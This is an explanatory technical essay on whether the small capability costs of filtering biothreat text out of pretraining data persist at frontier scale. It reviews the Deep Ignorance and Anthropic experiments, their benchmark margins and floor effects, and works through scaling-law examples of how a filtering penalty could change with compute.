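# Whether the small capability costs of filtering biothreat data persist at frontier model scale

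## What filtering removes, and how far the tested models are from the frontier

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure for large language models. Before training, the developer removes text on a chosen subject, such as biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, from the training corpus so that the model has no chance to learn it. Because hazardous and ordinary biology share a vocabulary and much of a literature, the filter will also remove some ordinary biology, which can make the model less capable. Two experiments published in 2025 found that this loss of capability was small or undetectable. One used models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the other used a model of undisclosed medium size.

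The most capable models are much larger than the ones tested, so a developer deciding whether to filter the training data for one of them has to rely on results from models trained with thousands of times less computation. The developer has to decide before training starts, and will already have paid for the run if the finished model turns out to be poor at immunology.

### Training, loss and compute

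A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are short words or fragments of words. The function's output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and every model discussed here has billions of them. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model. Software runs the model over the training text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Later stages turn the result into an assistant that follows instructions, but most of a model's information about virology or contract law comes from pretraining, so a developer who wants to keep a subject out of the model would intervene there.

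Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. For a text of N tokens it is the average

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Lower is better. Researchers can compute loss separately for different kinds of text, so a filtered model can have a high loss on the removed subject and a normal one on everything else (that is the hope, at any rate).

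Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A standard approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The factor of 6 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and about four more when training calculates how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the parameters used.

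### How a filter decides, and how it goes wrong

A filter scores every document in the corpus by how likely it is to be about the unwanted subject, and drops those that score above a threshold. Doing this accurately for hundreds of millions of documents is the hard part.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, provides the best-documented example of this filtering. Its full pipeline has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of terms fairly distinctive of biothreat-related writing, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus with no further check. This stage takes almost no compute because it only looks up words. The second stage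 is a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each remaining document is about the unwanted subject, and the pipeline removes those above a threshold. According to EleutherAI's own blog post on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the pipeline can screen more than 400 million documents using less than 1% of the compute that training takes. Any major drawback of filtering would therefore come from what the model fails to learn, rather than from running the filter.

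A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. Lowering its threshold catches more of the hazardous documents but also removes more of the harmless ones. Because hazardous documents are rare, most of what even a good filter removes can be harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in a thousand documents in a corpus of 400 million is hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would remove 380,000 hazardous documents and miss 20,000. It would also remove about 4 million harmless documents, which is more than 90% of everything it removes.

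O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. For the main part of pretraining, they discarded every document that the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. In the shorter final phase, which had a larger share of scientific and instructive text, they tried both the word list alone, which removed 9.36% of documents, and the word list with the classifier, which removed 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of what the word list flagged in that phase was harmless. EleutherAI said it was surprised that discarding so much benign text did so little visible damage, and expected better filters to remove far less.

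### What should go, what should stay, and how to tell

The forget domain is the subject matter that a filter is meant to keep the model from learning. The retain domain is everything else, including harmless biology. Most of the difficulty comes from boundary knowledge, which is legitimate knowledge close to the filtered subject, such as general virology. Vaccine researchers need this knowledge, and filtering is more likely to damage it than to damage the model's knowledge of history or algebra.

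To avoid using real instructions for causing harm, researchers test knowledge of the forget domain with a proxy, WMDP-Bio. This public test has about 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biothreats but harmless in itself, such as virology research and the history of biological weapons. A high score shows that a model has background knowledge, but not that it could help someone carry out an attack, which would also require other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, which excludes questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone.

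*Deep Ignorance* uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, college and professional subjects from law to physics, to measure the retain domain. It reports one score for the 53 subjects with little connection to the filtered material and another for high-school and college biology, to check whether benign biology knowledge survives. It leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The exclusion makes sense for keeping the two domains apart, but it means that neither score covers the MMLU subjects closest to the boundary, where a loss of capability would probably show first.

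To measure the benign capability cost of filtering, researchers need two models trained alike except that one used the filtered corpus and the other the full one. The cost is how much weaker the filtered model is in legitimate abilities. O'Brien and colleagues kept the architecture, training settings and number of training tokens the same across their models. Because the filtered corpus was smaller, the filtered models went through a little of it twice to reach the same total, so their training data was less varied but equal in quantity.

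Without a matched model trained on unfiltered data, a weak biology score could come from the filter or from many other decisions made in building the model. Reports from commercial developers are therefore of limited help. EleutherAI pointed out in 2025 that some developers, including OpenAI for its openly released gpt-oss models, said they had filtered their data for safety, but that none had described the method, the amount removed or the effect on the model's abilities.

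The effect of filtering can also be expressed as a compute penalty, the factor by which a filtered model needs more training compute than an unfiltered one to reach the same loss. If the filtered model needs 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the loss that the unfiltered model reached with 10²⁴, the penalty is 1.1. The text on which the loss is measured has to be specified, because the filter is meant to cause a large penalty on the forget domain, while a penalty on the retain domain is waste.

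### The distance in numbers

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. By the approximation above, each run took about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The best source on the frontier is Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 22,000 times the figure for the tested models.

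Other well-known models lie in between. All the estimates in the table except the last come from Epoch AI, and the multiples are calculated by division.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of one *Deep Ignorance* run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 1,700 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | about 6,600 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 20,000 |
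| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 22,000 |
| Claude Mythos | 10²⁷ (informal) | about 44,000 |

These estimates vary considerably in quality. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 and of its training set, so that estimate is solid. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI works from hardware and training time or, in some cases, from test scores. When Epoch AI checked the test-score method against models of known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Grok 4, Epoch AI relied on public statements by xAI that it calls "often vague", and warned of significant uncertainty. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the gap would be between 7,000-fold and 66,000-fold, and a developer's decision would be the same at either end of that range.

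Grok 4's total training compute is an imperfect comparison because part of it went to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. A filter on the pretraining corpus does not apply to that stage. xAI indicated at the launch that pretraining Grok 4 took the same compute as for Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's total compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap in pretraining alone is probably still close to 20,000-fold, or somewhat less.

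Little is known publicly about the training compute of the closed models of 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But calculating the total compute would also require the type of chip, the length of the run and the share of the time that the chips were doing useful work. The only figure in circulation is an informal estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, of about 10²⁷ FLOP each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. This is a guess based on how many chips a large AI company could have devoted to one three-month run in late 2025, so it belongs in the table only as a sign that the gap may have doubled.

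The newest model is not always the one trained with the most compute, as Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Still, Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 22,000-fold gap amounts to a little over six years of growth. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, so the question will apply to more than one or two companies' flagship models.

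If the factor of 22,000 were split evenly between a larger model and a larger corpus, each would grow about 150-fold, to roughly a trillion parameters and 80 trillion tokens. No developer has confirmed that split, and the real proportions surely differ. But a frontier model has more capacity to store what it learns, and it trains on far more text, some of which will overlap in content with the documents that the filter removed.

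The tested models differ from frontier models in more than compute. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, then used the rest of their budget for more filtering experiments. They say these models are not competitive with others of the same size. The models handle only text and had none of the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A model that scores 50% on a test where guessing scores 25% does not have much specialist biology knowledge for filtering to remove. Both the paper and the blog post leave the effect of scale to future work.

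Training a matched pair of models at full size, one filtered and one unfiltered, would settle the question directly, but the expense makes this unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and an unfiltered twin for comparison would cost about as much again. At that price, developers should care about even a modest penalty. If filtering carried a compute penalty of 1.1 on the retain domain, making up the difference on a run of that size would cost nearly $50 million.

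Estimating the capability loss at frontier scale therefore means extrapolating from smaller models across a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute. Larger models may lose less, because they learn more from the remaining text and can infer much of what the filter removed. They may also lose more, because only large models learn rare specialist details, so removing those details would have little effect on the smaller models tested.

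## What the 2025 experiments measured, and how small a cost they could detect

*Deep Ignorance* and a shorter report from Anthropic, both from August 2025, found that filtering led to little or no loss of capability. But their tests had too few questions to reliably detect a small loss, and for biology the smallest loss they could reliably detect was quite large.

### What the filters removed

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* has 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if biothreat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled collection. This criterion is loose enough that a random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which are common in ordinary medical writing. However, a document must contain at least two terms to be flagged. On a test set of labelled papers and web pages, the list caught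 98% of the documents it should have caught, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold very low, removing a flagged document if any part of it scored above about 1%. They also trained a model on data filtered with a 50% threshold. That filter removed 0.94% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 2.02% in the final phase, compared with 8.42% and 9.36% for the word list alone.

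The "strong filter" uses only the word list in both phases. The "weak filter" also uses only the word list in the main phase, but in the final phase it adds the classifier and replaces removed documents with ones that the word list flagged but the classifier cleared.

The filters mostly removed scientific papers from the final phase, chiefly on biomedicine, public health and virology. In a random sample, even the weak filter had removed a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients. Both are boundary knowledge that a medical researcher would want a model to have. Among web pages, the filters often removed non-technical articles about the economic and social effects of COVID-19, and they removed a text about monitoring droughts from a set of instruction examples. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rate on the real corpus,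 but they think it is probably high. Their experiment was a fairly harsh test of filtering because the filters removed a lot of harmless biomedical text.

Building and applying the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.1 × 10²² FLOP that one training run used in practice. (The standard approximation gives 2.3 × 10²², but the training software repeated some calculations to save memory.) About half of the filter's compute went to generating synthetic examples to train the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. Scanning the corpus took about 0.25% of training compute. That share should shrink for larger models, since scanning a document takes the same amount of compute whatever the model's size, while training on it takes more as the number of parameters rises.

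### Scores with and without filtering

Besides MMLU, O'Brien and colleagues used three tests of general language ability. PIQA covers everyday physical situations, LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. None needs specialist knowledge, so there is little reason to expect a biology filter to affect scores on them.

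The 2025 experiments used WMDP-Bio in two formats, a subset of 868 multiple-choice questions and a completion format with 1,076 questions. In the completion format, the model never saw the four options side by side, and its answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

The scores below are percentages from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models. Random guessing would score 25% on both WMDP-Bio formats and on MMLU.

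| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Word list | Word list ("strong filter") | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Word list | List and classifier ("weak filter") | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
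| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |
| List and classifier, 50% threshold | List and classifier, 50% threshold | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |

Filtering worked on the forget domain. Every filter except the lightest lowered completion scores to about the level of guessing and multiple-choice scores by 6 to 9 points. The lightest filter removed about a ninth as many documents in the main phase as the strong filter, but it lowered scores about 60% as much on average.

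The results for general abilities are harder to interpret. The weak-filter model averaged 57.9% over the four general tests and the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, but nearly all of that difference comes from LAMBADA. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during the final phase of training, then rose by almost 10 points when O'Brien and colleagues gave the model a short extra round of training on multiple-choice questions. Because LAMBADA scores depend so much on the most recent training data, it is hard to tell from them whether a biology filter had any effect. Without LAMBADA, the averages for all six models lie between 58.3% and 59.2%.

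MMLU is the most informative of the four. All five filtered models scored below the unfiltered one, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. This consistency is weaker evidence of a small loss than it looks, because all five comparisons use the same unfiltered model. If filtering had no effect, that model would still score highest of the six about one time in six.

Scores fell most, by 1.7 and 1.8 points, in the two models whose final phase used the word list alone. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge "slight regressions in MMLU" for the strong filter. A real effect is plausible, because scientific papers make up almost a quarter of the text in the final phase and the word list removes more of them than the classifier does.

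The measured drop in capability varies within the same paper. One table lists the unfiltered model's MMLU score as 45.70% instead of 44.92%, without explanation, which increases the weak filter's drop from 0.1 points to 1.0. After the extra training on multiple-choice questions, the gap between the unfiltered and weakly filtered models was 2.0 points.

At the end of the main phase, the unfiltered model scored 42.8% and the model with the word-list filter scored 43.5%. The model whose filter also used the classifier, and so removed fewer documents, scored only 41.0%. Removing less text seems unlikely to do more damage, so differences of a point or two between single training runs probably arise by chance.

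O'Brien and colleagues report MMLU results separately for benign biology and for other subjects, but only in a bar chart without exact scores. They describe the effects on general capabilities as minor.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out a wider range of information, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.96, was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, a written description of what to flag. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) Running that model over a whole training corpus would cost too much, so they used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored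 0.94.

These scores come from synthetic documents written by a language model, and they poorly predicted how well filtering would work on real training data. When Chen and colleagues filtered with both the small classifier and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and they used the small classifier alone for their main results.

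They then trained matched pairs of models from scratch, drawing the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it had as many documents as the unfiltered one. They describe the models only as "medium" in size, and do not give the parameter count, the number of training tokens or the share of documents removed.

On WMDP questions, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing gives:

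relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's, a difference of 29 correct answers per thousand questions.

The researchers tested harmless abilities in five areas: prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and natural science, which consists of MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At the threshold they selected, they found no significant drop in any of the five. They charted the results relative to the unfiltered model but did not give the underlying scores.

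The results at other thresholds give a better indication of where a cost would first appear. As the filter became more aggressive, it mainly hurt performance in natural science, as expected for a subject so close to the forget domain. Mathematics results rose at some thresholds and fell at others. There is no obvious reason a weapons filter would improve a model's mathematics, so those swings give some idea of how noisy the measurements are. The noise also affects the headline result. If Chen and colleagues chose their threshold from the same curves, the trade-off there probably looks a little better than it would with a fresh pair of models.

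### How small a loss would show up

The benign biology score in *Deep Ignorance* rests on 454 questions, 310 at high-school level and 144 at college level. (EleutherAI's testing software gives a standard error of 2.4 points for a score on the high-school part, which is about right for 300 questions.) The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a score p on n questions it is

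√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 454) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points for a model that scores 55%. It hardly changes for any score between 40% and 60%.

The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error than either score, √(2.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.3 points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.5 points. If a filtered and an unfiltered model got the same biology score, the filtered one could still truly be up to 6.5 points worse. If the true loss were 6.5 points, about half of experiments would measure a loss smaller than the margin. The true loss would have to be about 9 points for an experiment to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

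The biology test in *Deep Ignorance* could miss a 6.5-point loss in knowledge that the developer wants to keep. A model that scores 55% is 30 points above guessing, so it would lose more than a fifth of that margin. This is about two thirds of the reduction that Chen and colleagues counted as a success for knowledge they wanted to remove, which was a third of the margin.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same questions. The difference between the scores comes only from questions that exactly one model gets right. If those questions make up a share d of the test and the difference is small, its standard error is about √(d / n).

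If two models' scores of 55% were independent, d, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, would be about 50%, and the margin would be the same 6.5 points as before. If both models instead knew the same 40% of the answers and guessed independently on the rest, with a quarter of the guesses succeeding, each would still score 55%, but d would fall to 22.5% and the margin to 4.4 points. If d were 10%, the margin would be 2.9 points. EleutherAI has released the models, so anyone can measure d and do the paired comparison.

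The full MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the margin of error on the difference between two independent scores is about 1.2 points. But the two biology subjects account for only 3% of the questions, so a 10-point loss on them would lower the total score by 0.3 points, which is well within that margin.

For the same reason, the strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU cannot come from those two subjects alone. That is about 240 questions, more than half of the biology questions in the two subjects. If the drop is real, most of it must come from other subjects, perhaps medical ones such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. Scores for individual subjects would show whether it does.

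None of these margins accounts for random variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data will differ slightly if they start from different random parameters or see the documents in a different order, and the only way to measure this variation is to repeat the training. One run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues spent their budget on testing more filters instead of repeating runs.

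If the spread among the three MMLU scores from the end of the main phase is entirely due to chance, the 95% margin for the difference between two single runs is about 3.5 points, nearly three times the margin from the choice of questions alone. This is a crude estimate from only three runs.

*Deep Ignorance* reports "no observed degradation", so a loss of 10 points in school and college biology is unlikely, as is a loss of more than about 5 points in general knowledge. The results are still consistent with a loss of 2 or 3 points in either.

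In Anthropic's experiment, even the intended effect, a reported drop of 2.9 points, is close to the limit of what the test could detect. On a test the size of WMDP-Bio, the difference between two independent scores near 33% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues attach an uncertainty of ±0.4 points to each score without saying what it represents. It is very unlikely to be the ordinary sampling error, because an error that small would require about 14,000 questions, more than ten times as many as WMDP-Bio has. They may have a good reason for the smaller figure, such as repeated tests.

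Their natural science test has about 750 questions if it covers all of MMLU's biology and chemistry. If the model scored 35% on it, similar to its WMDP result, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would be 4 to 5 points, even after accounting for both models answering the same questions. That is nearly half of the model's 10-point advantage over guessing, so "no significant drop" would be consistent with a substantial loss.

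For prose and code, Chen and colleagues used perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), a more sensitive measure because every token in a text counts as a small test. If the difference in loss between two models varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, a million tokens would determine the average difference to within about 0.001, or 0.1% in perplexity. (The real margin would be somewhat wider because neighbouring tokens are related.) The finding that filtering did no harm to prose and code is therefore probably quite solid, but these are the abilities a weapons filter is least likely to damage. Perplexity on harmless biology text would be much more useful, and neither study reports it.

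### The floor effect

More questions or repeated training runs would narrow the margins, but they would not remove floor effects. If a model scores barely above guessing even without filtering, it has little of the tested knowledge to lose, so the test cannot detect a loss.

Suppose a model either has learned the answer to a four-option question or guesses at random. If it has learned a share k of the answers, it will score 25 + 75k per cent, so we can work out k from the score. Real models also have partial knowledge and use shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer, so this estimate of k is only rough.

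| Model | Test | Score | Implied share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unfiltered | WMDP | 33.7% | 12% |
| Anthropic, filtered | WMDP | 30.8% | 8% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, unfiltered | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | 43.0% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | 58.3% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | 64.6% | 53% |

The last two are openly available models that O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison. They are about the same size as the models in *Deep Ignorance* but were trained on far more text. A well-trained model of this size therefore has about twice as much knowledge in and around the forget domain as the baseline model O'Brien and colleagues used to measure the effect of filtering.

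Suppose a test has 100 questions on harmless but specialised virology, and a filter removes all the text from which a model could learn the answers. If a small unfiltered model had learned only 5 answers, it would score about 29%, and the filtered model would score 25% by guessing. A 4-point difference on 100 questions would be too small to distinguish from chance, so a researcher would conclude that filtering had done no harm. In a model that had learned 80 answers, the same filter could lower the score from 85% to 25%. Whether a larger model would lose that much depends on how much of the same knowledge it can learn from the remaining text.

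Anthropic's model scored 33.7%, which is close to chance and well below the 46% that someone could get on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. Without the natural science scores, there is no way to tell whether the model knew enough chemistry and biology for filtering to remove much of that knowledge.

Scores near guessing are less of a problem for *Deep Ignorance*, at least on tests of common knowledge. The unfiltered model scored well above guessing on PIQA and HellaSwag, and the filtered models matched it, which is good evidence that removing 8% of the documents did not damage general language ability at this size. High-school biology is probably unharmed too, since many textbooks and websites explain it. The results are much weaker evidence about specialist biology, because the model had learned little of it and the benign biology score does not cover virology.

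O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of biothreat knowledge are all multiple-choice, and they warn that removing so much data may affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard tests do not cover. According to EleutherAI, the models often fall into repetition and do not follow instructions, because they lack the later training that produces an assistant. Nobody could usefully ask them to do the kinds of tasks a biologist would give a frontier model, such as comparing two vaccine designs or finding the flaw in an experiment.

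The version that O'Brien and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 has the same scores and still covers only one model size. In the original paper, they called for larger, more capable filtered models and for "scaling trends" that developers could use to estimate how well filtering would carry over to such models.

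## Three ways a small cost can change as models grow

O'Brien and colleagues asked for trends across model sizes, but the capability cost of filtering could appear to rise or fall depending on whether researchers report it as a gap in test scores, a gap in loss, or a compute penalty. As models grow, the gap in loss can shrink while the compute penalty stays the same, or stay the same while the penalty grows. The gap in test scores can change differently from both. Whether a small cost persists at frontier scale therefore depends on which measure a developer cares about.

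### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a regular way. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models on images, video and mathematics and found that in each domain the loss closely followed a formula that can be written as

loss = floor + A × C^(−a).

C is the training compute, in any convenient unit. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, data and model size, since even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. The rest of the loss, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. A is the reducible loss at C = 1, and the exponent a determines how fast it falls. If a is 0.1, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 21%, whatever the starting point.

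Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the floor for language, because the loss of even the largest language models of 2020 was too far above it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a version of the law with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. They estimated the floor at about 1.69.

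Filtering could change any of the three numbers in the formula. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that changing the data alters the scaling law if the change loses information, but not if it preserves all of it. Filtering removes information by design, so there is no reason to assume that a model trained on filtered data follows the same law as one trained on all the data.

### A worked example

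The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an unfiltered model's reducible loss is C^(−0.1), where C = 1 is a run about the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* and C = 20,000 is roughly the frontier. The reducible loss then falls from 1 to 0.371 at the frontier. Suppose also that filtering has one of three effects on the loss for text in the retain domain.

**Filtering acts like a 20% cut in compute.** The filtered model's reducible loss is (0.8 × C)^(−0.1), which is 2.3% higher than the unfiltered model's at every size. The gap in loss shrinks from 0.023 at C = 1 to 0.008 at the larger size, where the unfiltered model's reducible loss is 0.371. At both sizes, the filtered model needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much compute to match the unfiltered one. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) similarly models data quality by linking it to an effective sample size.

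**Filtering raises the floor by 0.023.** This could happen if the retained text refers to facts that only the removed documents explain, so more training on the retained text would never recover them. The gap in loss is the same at every size, but the compute penalty grows. At C = 20,000, the filtered model's loss is 0.371 + 0.023 = 0.394 above the original floor. An unfiltered model would reach that loss at C = 0.394^(−10), or about 11,100, so the penalty is 20,000/11,100 ≈ 1.8.

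**Filtering lowers the exponent from 0.1 to 0.095.** The filtered model improves slightly less with each increase in compute. At C = 1 the two models have the same loss. At C = 20,000 the filtered model's reducible loss is 20,000^(−0.095) = 0.390, which is 0.019 higher than the unfiltered model's. The penalty is 20,000^0.05 ≈ 1.6.

| Effect of filtering | Loss gap at C = 1 | at C = 100 | at C = 20,000 | Penalty at C = 1 | at C = 100 | at C = 20,000 |
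|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% compute cut | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Floor raised by 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| Exponent lowered to 0.095 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.64 |

A constant gap in loss costs more compute in a larger model because the loss is falling more slowly there. For small gaps, the relation is approximately

penalty ≈ e^(gap / (a × reducible loss)).

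As the reducible loss approaches zero, even a tiny gap takes a lot of compute to close. With the lowered exponent, for example, the gap peaks at about C = 28,500 and then narrows because both models are approaching the same loss floor, but the penalty keeps rising.

These penalties follow the method of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which interpolates between unfiltered models of different sizes to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A developer might instead want to know how much more compute the filtered model would need to catch up with the unfiltered one. At C = 20,000, this measure gives slightly higher figures, about 1.9 for the raised floor and 1.7 for the lowered exponent. For a $490 million run, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, catching up would cost roughly an extra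 $120 million for the compute cut, $430 million for the raised floor and $330 million for the lowered exponent.

A changed exponent is the least familiar of the three effects. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found that adding layers to a model during training improved the exponent, which researchers have usually expected design changes to leave alone. A standard model needed 1.55 times as much compute to match theirs at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 times at 10²⁵. Data can also change the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) treats the exponent as a measure of how useful a pool of data is, and Rathi and Radford found that the exponent on the forget domain fell when they filtered out medical text. A developer would want that drop, but the worry is that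 a weaker version of the same effect could also affect boundary knowledge.

### How many sizes, and how precisely

Testing a single model size cannot distinguish these effects. At C = 1, the compute cut and the raised floor produce the same gap and the same penalty, while the lowered exponent produces neither. At C = 100, the compute cut and the lowered exponent are almost impossible to tell apart, with gaps of 0.0142 and 0.0147. By C = 20,000, the gap from the compute cut has shrunk to 0.008, while the gap from the lowered exponent has grown to 0.019.

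Testing at only one model size can even get the sign of the effect wrong. Below C = 1, the model with the lowered exponent would have a lower loss than the unfiltered one, so small experiments would suggest that filtering helps. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found a reversal of this kind with filters that remove low-quality web pages. They trained models repeatedly on a pool of about 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. At 15 million parameters, the smallest size, models trained on the unfiltered pool did worse than those trained on most of the filtered versions and seemed unlikely ever to overtake them. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough training. Quality filters remove far more text than a biothreat filter does, so we can infer little about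 biothreat filtering from the size at which this reversal happened.

If filtering had only one of the three effects, two widely separated model sizes would be enough to identify it, given precise measurements. A real filter could have all three at once. Estimating them separately takes at least three sizes, plus a fourth to test the fitted law on a result that wasn't used to fit it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend a few well-separated sizes over many similar ones. To compare two model designs, they used two sizes to fit the law and one to check it, covering about a thousandfold range of compute.

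Random variation between training runs makes precision harder to get. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives about 0.008 for a larger model trained on only 200 million tokens. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different sample of text, varied by 0.0002 to 0.003, depending on the training settings.

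Suppose that the standard deviation is 0.0027 and a researcher trains matched pairs at C = 1 and C = 100 to tell the compute cut from the raised floor. Between the two sizes, the gap shrinks by 0.0083 under the compute cut and stays the same under the raised floor. The change in the gap depends on four runs, so its standard error is 2 × 0.0027 = 0.0054 and its 95% margin is about 0.011, which is too wide to detect a difference of 0.0083 reliably. Training each model four times would reduce the standard error of each average loss to about 0.0013 and halve the margin to about 0.005, but it would take 16 runs, half of them at the larger size. A wider range of sizes also helps. Between C = 1 and C = 10,000, the gap under the compute cut shrinks by 0.0136, which single runs would usually detect.

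Real gaps may be smaller than those in the example. The law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts a reducible loss of about 0.37, not 1, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, and predicts that training it on 20% fewer tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.012. Detecting changes in a gap of that size would take measurements about twice as precise. Large runs are usually too expensive to repeat, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from a single run by measuring how much the results vary between the last few saved versions of the model.

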